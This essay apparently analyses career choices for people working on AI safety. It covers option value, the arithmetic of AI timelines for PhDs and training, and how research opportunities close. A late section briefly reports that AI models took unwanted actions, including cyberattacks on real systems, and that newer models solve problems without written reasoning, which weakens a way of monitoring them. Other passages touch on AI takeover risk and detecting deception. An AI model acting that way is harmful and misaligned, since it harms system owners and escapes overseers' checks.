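The assumption that committed people never improve, by contrast, favors the flexible person. A specialist whose impact grows by a fifth every five years, or a little under 4% a year, does exactly as well as the flexible person in the *q* = 0.2 column, whatever the chance of survival. Many people probably improve at least that fast early in their careers.

The original figures suit decisions about donations better than decisions about careers. As 80,000 Hours noted in the same article, people can easily redirect donations to a better cause, but not their working lives. A donor who reviews her giving every year may reasonably set *q* close to 1.

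### Why options go unused

Most career options go unused, but this alone does not show that anyone made a mistake. If 100 people in the graduate's position all take the software job, then under the probabilities from the first example, the government post is closed to 40 of them after five years. It is open to another 30, but moving would not be an improvement for them. The other 30 ought to move, and 6 of them do. So 94 people leave their option unused, but only 24 of them should have moved. Even if everyone who ought to move did, 70 options would go unused.

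Taking the option may have been a good decision even for the 30 people who had no need to move, just as buying fire insurance can be sensible for someone who never has a fire. An option of this kind can also help without being used, by letting a person take a risk that she would otherwise refuse. *The Option Value of Human Capital* describes two such protections in an American college education. Students can quit once they have learned more about what they would earn, and graduates can fall back on jobs that don't require a degree. A graduate who finds good work never needs the second protection, but it made enrolling less risky. Similarly, an open invitation to return to the software company might give someone the confidence to join a non-profit that has money for only one year.

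A fallback can be valuable because it changes what a person is willing to try. The career formula leaves this benefit out, so she should add it if her fallback really has that effect. Desai argued in The Harvard Crimson that collecting safety nets becomes a habit. If he was right, a fallback may often not change what she is willing to try.

Only the 24 people who should have moved but didn't wasted their options. Supporters of building career capital recognise this danger. *The career and the community* argues that effective altruists put too much weight on new graduates going directly into the movement's causes and too little on jobs that might let them do more good later. But it also warns that many people keep building career capital "without ever using it to pursue their true goals".

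Of the 40 people who found the post closed, some had a real option that expired. Others never had one, perhaps because the post required a citizenship they didn't hold, which they would have learned by asking. Desai describes students who make a similar mistake about money, believing that one start-up or one spell at a hedge fund will pay for the political or charitable work they really want to do. If the money never arrives, all they had was a hope of getting an option.

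A firmer resolve to move would help the 24, but it would do nothing for someone who was never eligible and might harm those who are right to stay. Someone who never looks at other jobs cannot tell whether she had no need to move or failed to, and it is more comfortable to believe she had no need.

Counting unused options also misses people who kept too few options and had none when they needed one. 80,000 Hours mentions an acquaintance who took a highly specialised hospitality degree and discovered several years later that he hated working in hotels.

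### Options that fail when they matter most

The chance that a person will use an option can vary with the situation, and the option is worth much less if she is least likely to use it when the stakes are highest. Lukas Gloor, who writes about preventing future suffering, made a similar argument in 2018 about leaving moral questions to future generations.

The argument Gloor criticised is about human extinction. Nobody knows whether it would be good for humanity to spread through space, since that could create vast amounts of happiness or of suffering. If humanity survives, wiser descendants can study the question and decide against it, but if humanity dies out, nobody can make that choice. Survival therefore seems to keep a valuable option open. Gloor replied that if wise and unselfish people are in charge, the future will probably go well anyway. The futures with the most suffering are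 more likely to be ones in which such people have lost control, and then nobody will use the option. A later post, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, quotes Gloor and states this argument in its title.

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) illustrates the point with invented numbers for four equally likely cases. If well-meaning people control the future, spreading through space is worth 100 on a moral view in which creating good lives is valuable, or −10 on one in which preventing bad lives matters most. If indifferent people control it, spreading through space is worth −5 or −100 on the same two views. The option to stay on Earth turns the −10 into 0, because well-meaning people would stay if they came to hold the second view. This raises the average by 2.5. The option doesn't change the −100, because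 indifferent people can't be relied on to use it. If they could, it would add another 25.

Gloor concluded that the option has some value, because descendants will know more and even a careful civilisation might have some serious harms left to avoid. Rozendal's *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a 2019 thesis, also finds a small value. It sorts futures by whether people are able to change course and whether they would want to, and locates the option value where both are true. A career option has the same two requirements. People who were never eligible for a post can't move to it, and many who are eligible but stay where they are don't want to move.

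Gloor's argument applies to careers only by analogy. The person who will decide in five years is the graduate herself, not a stranger in a distant century, and she will probably still share most of her present aims. One reader of the later post commented that the argument for keeping options open works best for a person's own options, but added that people can still lose their ideals, become selfish or be corrupted. Another reader complained that the title made an argument about extinction sound like an argument against option value in general.

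In Gloor's case, having the wrong people in control both makes the option necessary and stops anyone from using it. Some career options have the same weakness. An engineer might save money so that she can afford to leave her company if it becomes reckless, but keep her savings in the company's shares. A scandal that shows she ought to leave may also wipe out those savings. Or the company might become reckless so slowly that she gets used to each change along with everyone else.

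Suppose that 80% of the situations in which a person ought to switch are mild, and that switching then gains 2 units. The other 20% are grave, and switching gains 20. She acts in 60% of the mild cases but only 10% of the grave ones. Before any holding cost, and taking it as given that she ought to switch, the option is worth

0.8 × 2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 20 × 0.1 = 1.36.

Multiplying the average gain of 5.6 by the average chance of use, 50%, gives 2.8, about twice the option's true value. With a holding cost of 2, the option would look worth keeping but would actually lose 0.64. The gain in the career formula therefore has to be the average over only the cases in which she would switch, which is 2.72 here.

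She would not notice the problem from her record. She uses her option half the time, which looks respectable, but nearly all of those uses are in mild cases. Grave cases account for 4 of the 5.6 units she could gain, and she gains only 0.4 of those 4. Raising her chance of acting in grave cases from 10% to 50% would add 1.6 units, compared with only 0.64 for acting in every mild case.

People can also be more likely to use an option when the stakes are higher. A crisis may lead someone to leave a job they would never leave for a slightly better offer. If the person acts in 10% of the mild cases and 60% of the grave ones, the option is worth 2.56, while multiplying the averages gives 1.12. If someone ignores small improvements but would resign over a serious danger, her option is worth more than one would guess from her record.

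The value of an option also depends on what a person is unsure about. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that leaving a decision to later generations is worth more to someone who doubts her own moral views than to someone who doubts that those generations will be altruistic. Similarly, the graduate has a good reason to keep both research and policy open if she doesn't know which will matter more. But keeping an option open doesn't protect her against the risk that she will no longer care about AI safety after five years at the software company.

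## How short AI timelines change the value of waiting

A PhD is the longest detour the graduate's friends suggest, so AI timelines should matter most for that choice. If transformative AI arrives in her fourth year, she may have missed the period when her work could have made a difference. Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, quantified that risk in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023).

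Lawsen started from Metaculus forecasts of when someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Metaculus is a website where members predict future events. Their median forecast was July 2027, but the probabilities were spread widely, with only 7% on 2027 itself, 25% on a date before August 2024 and 11% on no AGI before 2050. They put 41% on a date after January 2029, about six years ahead, and 9% on AGI having already arrived. If it had not, someone starting a six-year PhD had a 41/91, or 45%, chance of finishing before AGI. If work done after AGI is useless, the delay cuts the expected value of a career to 45% of what it was. The PhD is then worth doing only if it multiplies the person's impact by more than 91/41, or about 2.2.

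The forecasts are now out of date, but the method works with any others. It assumes that the share of a career's value that survives the delay equals the chance of finishing the PhD before AGI. That is right if nearly all of a person's impact comes just before AGI. If every year of work before AGI counts equally, the cases where AGI comes late matter more, because they contain more years. Suppose AGI arrives after 2.5 years on average in the early cases and after 13 in the later ones, except for the 11% of cases where it does not arrive within a 40-year career. A six-year delay would then leave 61% of the expected working years before AGI, and the PhD would only have to multiply impact by 1.6 to make up for the delay.

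### What the calculation leaves out

Lawsen did not think anyone should base a decision on the 45% figure. Forecasts of this kind are unreliable, and Lawsen thought the extra uncertainty should spread the probabilities over a wider range of dates, which makes planning for a single year even less sensible. But a wider range includes more very early dates as well as more late ones, and the early dates are a reason against doing a PhD.

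A PhD is also partly work. Lawsen compared it to an entry-level research job and pointed out that Collin Burns had produced a notable alignment paper in the second year of a PhD, though students in American programmes may spend the first year or two mostly in classes. If a student does half as much good during the PhD as she would in a job, the multiple she needs falls from 2.2 to 1.6. Some careers also more or less require the degree. A person who skips it then gets a different career rather than the same one six years sooner, and she may spend its first years learning the basics anyway.

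Lawsen's main reason was personal fit. PhDs differ greatly in how much direction the supervisor gives and how closely the group works together, and some people find them miserable. How well a person suits a particular PhD can easily matter more than a few years' difference in a median forecast.

Some of Lawsen's points favour going straight to work. Many jobs don't require a PhD, so starting one before checking whether you need it looks like a clear mistake. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from something like current methods, and academics find it harder than company researchers to work on the most advanced models. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* adds that students may wait months or years to learn whether a project worked, and often have only one supervision meeting a week. But one independent researcher, who had skipped a PhD largely because industry paid better, told Lawsen that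 not having one had made it harder to learn rigorous research and gain credibility.

Tristan Cook replied that these points did not support the title. He argued that timelines had shortened in the preceding few years, so presumably fewer people should be doing PhDs, and those who do one should be a better fit than was needed before. Lawsen doubted that anyone could usefully work out how many people a community should send into each path. But individuals can apply Cook's point about fit without knowing that number. A person who was only just suited to a PhD when she expected AGI in 25 years may have good reason to turn it down if she now expects it in five.

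Benjamin Todd raised a different objection, that Lawsen's calculation treats a year of work as equally valuable whenever it happens. Todd thought earlier work could be worth several times as much, because the field was growing and some research has to happen in sequence. Todd also thought that changing someone's median AGI timeline from 25 years to 20 would hardly affect the choice, but that the probability of AGI within ten years could affect it a lot.

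Lawsen answered that other omissions favored doing the PhD. People working just before AGI will know much better what it looks like, and experienced researchers may become more useful as junior people who need direction join the field. Work after AGI probably has some value too. If it were worth a fifth as much as work before AGI, the 45% would rise to 56%, and the PhD would need to multiply impact by 1.8 instead of 2.2.

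### A rule for delays

A simple rule covers delays of any length. Let *h* be the hazard rate, the chance per year that the graduate's work stops mattering, given that it still matters, and assume *h* is constant. The chance that her work still matters after *t* years is then e^(−*ht*). Let *V* be her expected total impact if she starts work now, weighting each year's work by the chance that it comes in time.

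Suppose she first trains for *T* years, achieves nothing during them, and then has the same career with every year's impact multiplied by *m*. Each year of that career comes *T* years later than it would have, so it is e^(−*hT*) times as likely to count. Her expected total is *m*e^(−*hT*)*V*. Training is therefore the better choice if

*m* > e^(*hT*).

The median time left, *M*, is about 0.69/*h*, so the rule can be rewritten as *m* > 2^(*T*/*M*). A delay as long as the median therefore has to double her impact. The rule holds whether her impact is level or rises steeply with experience, because *V* cancels out. One of Lawsen's replies to Todd is that a PhD mostly replaces a person's most junior years. The rule can account for this through *m*, which is larger if she would enter her first job at a level that otherwise takes three years to reach.

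Todd gave an example on The Cognitive Revolution of someone who trains for a year and becomes 20% more productive. Todd thought she would recover the lost time in roughly four or five years. If she does nothing useful while training, she needs five years of work afterwards to break even, since each one gains her a fifth of a year's impact. Training therefore increases her total impact only if she has more than six years, including the training year. With five years in all, she would achieve 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 years' worth of impact at her original productivity, instead of 5. If she can do half her usual work while training, any total over three and a half years is enough.

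With a constant hazard rate h, the same year of training is worthwhile if e^h is less than 1.2, which means the median time left is more than about 3.8 years. This threshold is below six years because the time left might be very long. At a median of 3.8 years, training has about a two-thirds chance of leaving her worse off, but the gains in the other third of cases, where she gets more than six years, offset the losses. Someone who judges the decision afterwards by whether AI arrived "too soon" will often call a reasonable choice a mistake. If she does half her usual work during the year, the median only has to exceed 2.1 years.

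Assuming a single date for AI's arrival instead of a range can badly distort the estimated value of waiting, especially for careers in which most of the impact comes late. In an online discussion of policy careers, one participant estimated that a year's delay would reduce lifetime impact by 10–20%, assuming that AI would arrive in about 20 years and that four promotions before then would each triple a person's impact. If the promotions come every four years, the delay removes one year at 81 times the starting level, which is 17% of the total.

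Another participant replaced the fixed date for AI's arrival with a 5% chance each year, and assumed that impact grows by 30% a year until it reaches 100 times its starting level. The loss from the delay fell to 6.6%. Most of that loss comes from the 5% chance that AI arrives during the extra year, and the rest comes from losing a year before retirement. A person who could use the extra year to become 7% more productive, or to find a path that is 7% better, should take the year.

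The hazard rate may not stay constant. In the same example, lowering it to 2% for the first ten years and raising it to 7% after that increased the loss from delay to about 8%, because the most productive years then fall when the risk is highest. The rule is accurate enough to show whether a year's training has to add 5% or 50%, but not whether it has to add 7% or 8%.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

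Forecasts changed quickly during 2026. The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

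A larger change came in November. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that the frontier AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In the AI Futures Project's response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expected that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report would happen by then.

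Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of that month's updates, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human experts, by 2030. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI, would lead to AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, who was debating him, gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

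The latest dates for AGI come from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events), whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May. Their median was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). They were forecasting AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

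The gap between 2027 and 2050 exists partly because these people were not all predicting the same event, but they also disagree about what happens once AI does most AI research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the sceptics' case, which is mainly that each gain in capability takes more money and computing power than the last. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than on the benchmarks behind the most aggressive forecasts.

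Recent experience is some evidence against the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it, superforecasters and the general public most of all. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to move the panel's 2050 date earlier, especially since its members answered before the November evidence. It doesn't show who is right about 2027, because someone can predict test scores well for 18 months and still be wrong about whether AI will speed up its own progress.

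The table applies the rule for delays to medians across this range, counting from December 2026. It shows by what factor a period of training must multiply a person's impact if she does no useful work during it.

| Median time left | 1 year of training | 3 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (end of 2027) | 2.0 | 8.0 | 64 |
| 4 years (end of 2030) | 1.19 | 1.68 | 2.8 |
| 14 years (end of 2040) | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
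| 24 years (end of 2050) | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.19 |

The claim in Lawsen's title holds for the bottom half of the table but not the top half. If the median is 2040 or 2050, a PhD that raises a person's impact by half is worth doing, and her fit with the programme matters more than the date. With a median of 2030, the same PhD is far from worth doing, and with a median of 2027, even a single year of training has to double her impact to be worthwhile. Todd's comment that the choice is sensitive to the chance of AGI within ten years fits the table well.

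### When a person's impact peaks

The table assumes that the forecasts give the date when a person's work stops mattering. On The Cognitive Revolution, Todd argued that people should instead plan for the time when they can have the most impact. For someone who works on AI, that probably means the years immediately before and after AGI. Todd mentioned that the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra had put the expected length of a new marriage at ten years, averaging over the dates when the world might change too much for anyone to plan further. Ten years seemed slightly long to Todd for a career, but Todd thought everyone should plan for at least five to ten.

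The useful period can also end before AGI is obvious. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until AI reaches some capability from the time until a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Two people who agree on every forecast could still have time horizons ten years apart if one is a researcher whose results must reach a company before it trains a particular model and the other hopes to help a government cope with mass unemployment afterwards.

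If impact is concentrated in a peak, training can be worthwhile even when much less time remains. Suppose an ordinary year of work is worth 1 unit and the last year before AGI is worth 10. With two years left, a person who starts work now achieves 11 units. If she spends the first year training and becomes 20% more productive, she achieves 12. Without the peak, training would be worthwhile only if more than six years remained. But if only one year is left, she loses all 10 units by training. With a constant hazard rate, the gain and the loss cancel out and the 3.8-year threshold does not change, because she is just as likely to miss the peak as to miss an ordinary year.

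Todd's point therefore makes training more attractive only for people who expect a slow transition with plenty to do after AGI. They can add those years to the median in the table. For people whose best chance comes before AGI, the point implies that they have less time.

### News that arrives too late

After choosing between starting work and training first, the graduate can still change course as she learns more about when AI will arrive. In replying to Todd, Lawsen noted that she can go back and train if AI turns out to be far off, but if she learns only when AI arrives that timelines were short, it is too late to act. That gives her a reason to act as though timelines were somewhat shorter than she believes.

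Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in fifteen, and someone planning a career in AI safety won't find out which for two years. Her work counts only until AI arrives, and three years of training would raise her yearly impact from 1 to 1.5.

- If she trains at once, she achieves nothing in the short case and 12 × 1.5 = 18 in the long one, an average of 9.
- If she works throughout, she achieves 2 or 15, an average of 8.5.
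- If she works for two years and then trains if AI has not arrived, she achieves 2 or 2 + 10 × 1.5 = 17, an average of 9.5.

Training immediately is better than working throughout, but working first and keeping the option to train is better than either. The job with immediate impact is the flexible choice here, because she can still train later but cannot take back a commitment to long preparation.

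This advantage depends on how likely she is to use the option to train later. Someone with a salary and colleagues who rely on her may not go back to being a student at 25, even when she should. If she goes back with probability *q*, working first is worth 8.5 + *q*, so it beats training immediately only if *q* is more than one half.

The case for working first also depends on there being no warning. Lawsen pointed out that dropping out of a PhD is easier than getting into one. If she is already training, and learns after a year that AI will arrive in one more year, she can leave and do one year's work. Training at once is then worth 1 in the short case and 18 in the long one, an average of 9.5, the same as working first. The forecasts of November 2026 were a warning of this kind. A PhD student who believed them had perhaps a year to leave and do something else. That is enough time for someone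 who already has contacts at an organisation that is hiring, but not much use to someone who would have to start looking.

How much a person should favour plans that assume short timelines therefore depends on whether there will be advance warning of powerful AI, and on whether they are more likely to leave a job or quit a course of study. Someone who finds it hard to leave jobs but easy to quit courses should favour such plans less than Lawsen's remark suggests.

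### The case for longer horizons

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that people should hold broad AI timelines rather than short or long ones. Informed people disagree, and many are themselves very unsure, so a reasonable person should spread their probabilities over decades. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away.

Ord once thought there was no longer time to write another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, counting the planning, the contract, the writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for readers to take it up. But Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five. The book would keep 80% of the value it would have without time pressure, so, timing aside, it would only have to be 1.25 times as good as a project with an immediate effect. Ord thinks the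 best of a person's options is often several times as good as the second best, and guessed that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should keep to it in about half of cases. Other projects of this kind include doing a PhD, founding an organisation, starting a research field or rising through the ranks of government.

Two of Ord's projects illustrate the gains. Giving What We Can, which Ord and William MacAskill started in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. Ord also nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival, because he feared that AGI was too close. Ord chose to mention these successes, and plenty of people have founded organisations that failed. But they show that a worry about running out of time can be mistaken.

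The 80% figure depends on Ord's timelines, which were longer than some others even when he gave them. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of transformative AI within five years should expect the book to keep only 50% of its value, so it would need to be twice as good as the alternative. If her median were two years, with a constant hazard rate, the book would keep only 18%.

Breadth does matter for someone who can't decide whom to believe. Suppose the graduate gives equal weight to a median of one year and a median of 14, and a year of work does equal good in both cases. A year of training then has to raise her impact by only 8.5%. This is close to the 5% required in the slow case, and far below the 100% required in the fast one, because most of her expected working years are in the slow case. Todd's 20% is well above 8.5%. Training with that 20% gain would be a mistake only if a year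 of work did at least about five times as much good in the fast case as in the slow one.

### Whether work counts for more if time is short

Some people think effort has more leverage if timelines are short, meaning that the same effort would change the outcome more. In the comments on Lawsen's post, Todd imagined giving equal probability to timelines under ten years, medium ones and longer ones, and suggested that the best division of people among them might still be 70%, 15% and 15%. If the value of an extra person in each scenario is inversely proportional to the number already working on it, that division implies that effort has nearly five times as much leverage under short timelines as under either of the others. Todd's figures were an illustration and apply to a whole community. One person's decision also depends on what she can do without training.

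One of Ord's readers gave a fuller case. This reader put a 25% chance on the full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, and thought most people should focus on short timelines for the following reasons:

- Few people are working on the problem now, so each one counts for more.
- The world will have changed less by the time AI arrives, which makes it easier to aim work at the right target.
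- Short timelines are riskier, and there is usually more to gain from working on a riskier situation.
- People tend to think more practically about events that are close.

The reader also argued that work aimed at short timelines remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is of little use if AI comes soon. A method for detecting deception in today's models might still help in ten years, and the people who developed it would be more experienced by then. A half-finished PhD or a junior government post may contribute very little by 2028. The argument seems right for much technical work, but less so for projects tailored to the companies and officials now in charge, many of which Ord expects to have been replaced by 2035.

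*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, questions the general claim that people have more leverage if AI timelines are short. The note compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that the value of reducing the risk of an AI takeover is the size of the reduction multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. People who make this claim about short timelines usually consider only the size of the reduction.

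The two researchers separately estimated how good the future would be, as a share of the best achievable. One gave 0.21 for the 2027 scenario, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both rated the 2035 scenario highest because they thought a very sudden change would make it easier for a few people to seize power, while a late one would give authoritarian governments more influence. Preventing a takeover in 2035 is therefore worth 29% more than preventing one in 2027 by the first researcher's estimates, and 54% more by the second's. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do more good there.

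Forethought thought it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet that condition, since skilled people will be scarce if time is short. For donors, it favoured timelines closer to 2035, because new organisations need time before they can spend large sums well, and a slower transition might let donors pay for AI systems to do safety research. For people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, such as making AI-assisted coups harder, it tentatively favoured timelines of around 2045, since an AI takeover is less likely to undo their work if AI comes late.

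The numbers are weak evidence. The two researchers' estimates differ by a factor of nearly five in the 2027 scenario, and they wrote that on another day they could have ranked short timelines first. They also left aside how likely each scenario is. If someone thinks 2027 is three times as likely as 2035, that far outweighs a 29% or 54% difference. But their distinction between kinds of contribution still holds. A person who can already do useful safety research loses a lot by leaving it to prepare for 2035. Someone who would first need two years of training loses less by preparing for 2035, because she had little to offer in the 2027 scenario anyway. The graduate is somewhere in between, since she isn't experienced but the non-profit thinks she is good enough to start next month.

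### One student's two paths

A first-year university student worked through a similar choice in 2026 with invented numbers. The student could sprint into technical research, or stay at university, learn the foundations and perhaps help build the field. If timelines are short, the sprint achieves 5 units and the slower path nothing. If they are medium, the sprint achieves only 2 units, because the student runs out of savings without having learned the foundations, while the slower path achieves 50. If short and medium timelines are equally likely, the sprint is worth 3.5 units on average and the slower path 25. Even at an 80% chance of short timelines, the slower path is worth 10 units and the sprint 4.4. The sprint is better only if that chance is above about 91%.

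The sprint gains 5 units if timelines are short and loses 48 if they are medium, so it needs odds of 48 to 5 in favour of short timelines to break even. Changing either the gain or the loss changes that threshold a great deal.

| Change to the student's numbers | Chance of short timelines above which sprinting is better |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| The slower path also achieves 3 units if timelines are short | 96% |
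| The slower path achieves 10 units instead of 50 if timelines are medium | 62% |
| The sprint achieves 25 units instead of 5 if timelines are short | 66% |
| The sprinter trains later and achieves 40 units if timelines are medium | 67% |
| Both of the last two changes | 29% |

The 50 is the most doubtful of the student's figures. It means a few years of preparation make a person 25 times as effective as someone who started working straight away. That could be true of someone who founds a successful field or organisation, but the average has to include everyone who tries and doesn't. The 2 is also doubtful, since a person who has spent three years doing research has usually learned from it and can often still go to graduate school.

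Nearly all of the sprint's loss in the medium scenario comes from assuming that the sprinter never changes course. If the sprinter would go back and train once it was clear that there was time, and if work in the short scenario has five times the student's original value, a 30% chance of short timelines is enough to justify starting now. Lifland and colleagues' lowest estimate in November was a 35% chance that all white-collar work would be automated before 2028. A student who accepts that figure but would never leave a job to study again should still take the slower path, because starting now would require a 66% chance of short timelines.

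## How chances to influence research and policy open and close

AI timelines limit how long the graduate's options can last, but an option can lose most of its value well before transformative AI arrives. Suppose AI takes until 2036 and she applies to the non-profit again in 2032. By then every large company may run the kind of test she would have helped to design in 2027, hundreds of other people may know how to run it, and AI models may do most of the work. The non-profit might still hire her, but her joining would make less difference. A government post can lose value more abruptly, because legislators may settle a question in one session and leave it alone for years.

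### A growing field

In a reply to Lawsen, Todd guessed that the AI safety community was growing by more than 40% a year and would still be growing by at least 10–20% a year when the main danger arrived. Todd reasoned that a year of field-building is therefore worth 10–20% more if done a year earlier. This difference compounds, so if the field grows by 10% a year, field-building done now is worth about 2.6 times (1.1^10) as much as the same work done in ten years. If the field grows by 20% a year, it is worth about 6 times (1.2^10) as much.

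Todd's reasoning fits recruiters and teachers, whose early recruits go on to bring in others. For researchers, the reason has to be that the first people in a field take the best projects, so each later arrival adds less. The factors of 2.6 and 6 assume that doubling the field halves what an extra person adds. If that amount falls only with the square root of the field's size, the factors are 1.6 and 2.5.

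Growth in the field also makes training harder to justify. By the rule for delays, a six-year PhD has to multiply a person's impact by 1.35 to break even if the median date for AI is 2040. If each year's work also loses value as fast as the field grows, the required multiple rises to 2.4 at 10% growth and 4 at 20%. At 20% growth, Todd's example of a year's training that makes someone 20% more productive would just break even, even if transformative AI never came.

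Ord accepts that this effect is sometimes larger than the risk of finishing too late. His estimate that a book keeps 80% of its value accounts only for that risk. Five years of growth at 10–20% a year would reduce the 80% to between 32% and 50%, so the book would have to be two to three times as good as work with an immediate effect.

The field is still small enough for a single employer to change its size noticeably. On The Cognitive Revolution, Todd estimated that 1,000 to 2,000 people work full-time on the risk of losing control of AI, while perhaps 100,000 to a million work on making it more capable. Mathur (2026) reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects when it decided to move more than 100 others. A group of 100 is 5–10% of the number Todd estimated work on loss of control, though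 some of those moved will work on security, which Todd may not have counted.

In *It's still up to us in 2027*, an 80,000 Hours appeal to people who have been building career capital, Rodriguez (2026) writes that many safety organisations cannot grow as fast as they need to because they can't find staff who already understand the field and can direct their own work. If the supply of beginners is growing faster than the supply of such people, training that turns a beginner into an experienced researcher avoids much of the fall in the value of their work. Suppose the number of beginners grows by 20% a year and the number of experienced researchers by 5%. Over six years, the value of a beginner's work would fall by two-thirds, while the value of an experienced researcher's work would fall by only a quarter.

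### Work that has to happen in order

Todd's other reason for urgency was that 100 people working for one year achieve far less than ten people working for ten years. Some research cannot start until other research is finished. To find out whether a training method still prevents deception in larger models, a team has to develop the method, wait for the larger models and test it again, and hiring more people does not shorten the wait.

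The last useful date for starting a long project can come years before AI does. Suppose a project needs four years and the median date for AI is also four years away. With a constant hazard rate, a team that starts now has a 50% chance of finishing before AI arrives. That chance falls to 35% if the team starts in two years and 25% if it starts in four.

This matters most for projects that nobody else will start. Once the non-profit has started a project, the graduate's absence delays it only if the rest of the work has to wait for a step she would have done. She might contribute more by joining in the third year with better skills. Someone thinking of starting a new line of research has a much stronger reason to hurry than someone who would be the twentieth member of an existing team.

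### Methods that settle or go out of use

Early researchers can help choose a field's methods, while later ones mostly refine them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, described it as a safety measure that also made models far more useful and so sped up the whole industry. Once companies had built their products on it, a newcomer could improve the method but had little say in whether companies used it.

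A method can also fall out of favour while people are still training in it. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, used to aim mainly at a full explanation of neural networks, by breaking them into parts people can understand. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced in December that the team now puts more weight on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A student who began a six-year PhD in 2022 to pursue the older aim would finish after two of the field's best-known employers had changed direction. Much of what she had learned about the insides of models would still be useful, but she would have done better to choose a programme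 that didn't depend on one research agenda.

Lindsey's reasons for the 18 months mostly concern problems that Anthropic already has, not a forecast of when AI will arrive. Its models have taken unwanted actions, including cyberattacks on real systems, and somebody has to work out why. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but newer models can solve more problems without writing it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its earlier models. As written reasoning becomes less reliable, the ability to inspect a model's internal activity becomes more valuable. The graduate could therefore lose one research option and gain another without changing fields.

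### Skills that AI takes over

Someone who spends three years learning to write and run experiments may find that AI does both by the time they finish. How soon that will happen is uncertain, and the evidence from late 2026 is mixed.

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled came from an 11-week study that included interviews with staff. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that in interviews and informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were true for every part of the work, progress should have much more than doubled, so either the staff overestimated their productivity or AI helps least with the tasks that hold research up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*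 quotes METR's findings that it was told AI mostly assisted people and did little on its own, but that it saw signs this would soon change.

The doubling is uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how strong the case is.

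Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in an October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the report, adds that the share of changes handed entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. That share would reach half in 2030 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or around the end of 2027 if it kept growing by the same proportion. Two measurements are too few to tell which projection is right, and the difference matters to someone choosing a three-year course.

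Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since attributed the recent leap in new models' abilities to AI's help in building them, as Mathur (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had earlier told Big Technology, in *Far from RSI?* (2026), that the industry was "pretty far from the end state" of AI that improves itself without people. The remarks are compatible, since AI can speed up researchers a great deal before it replaces them.

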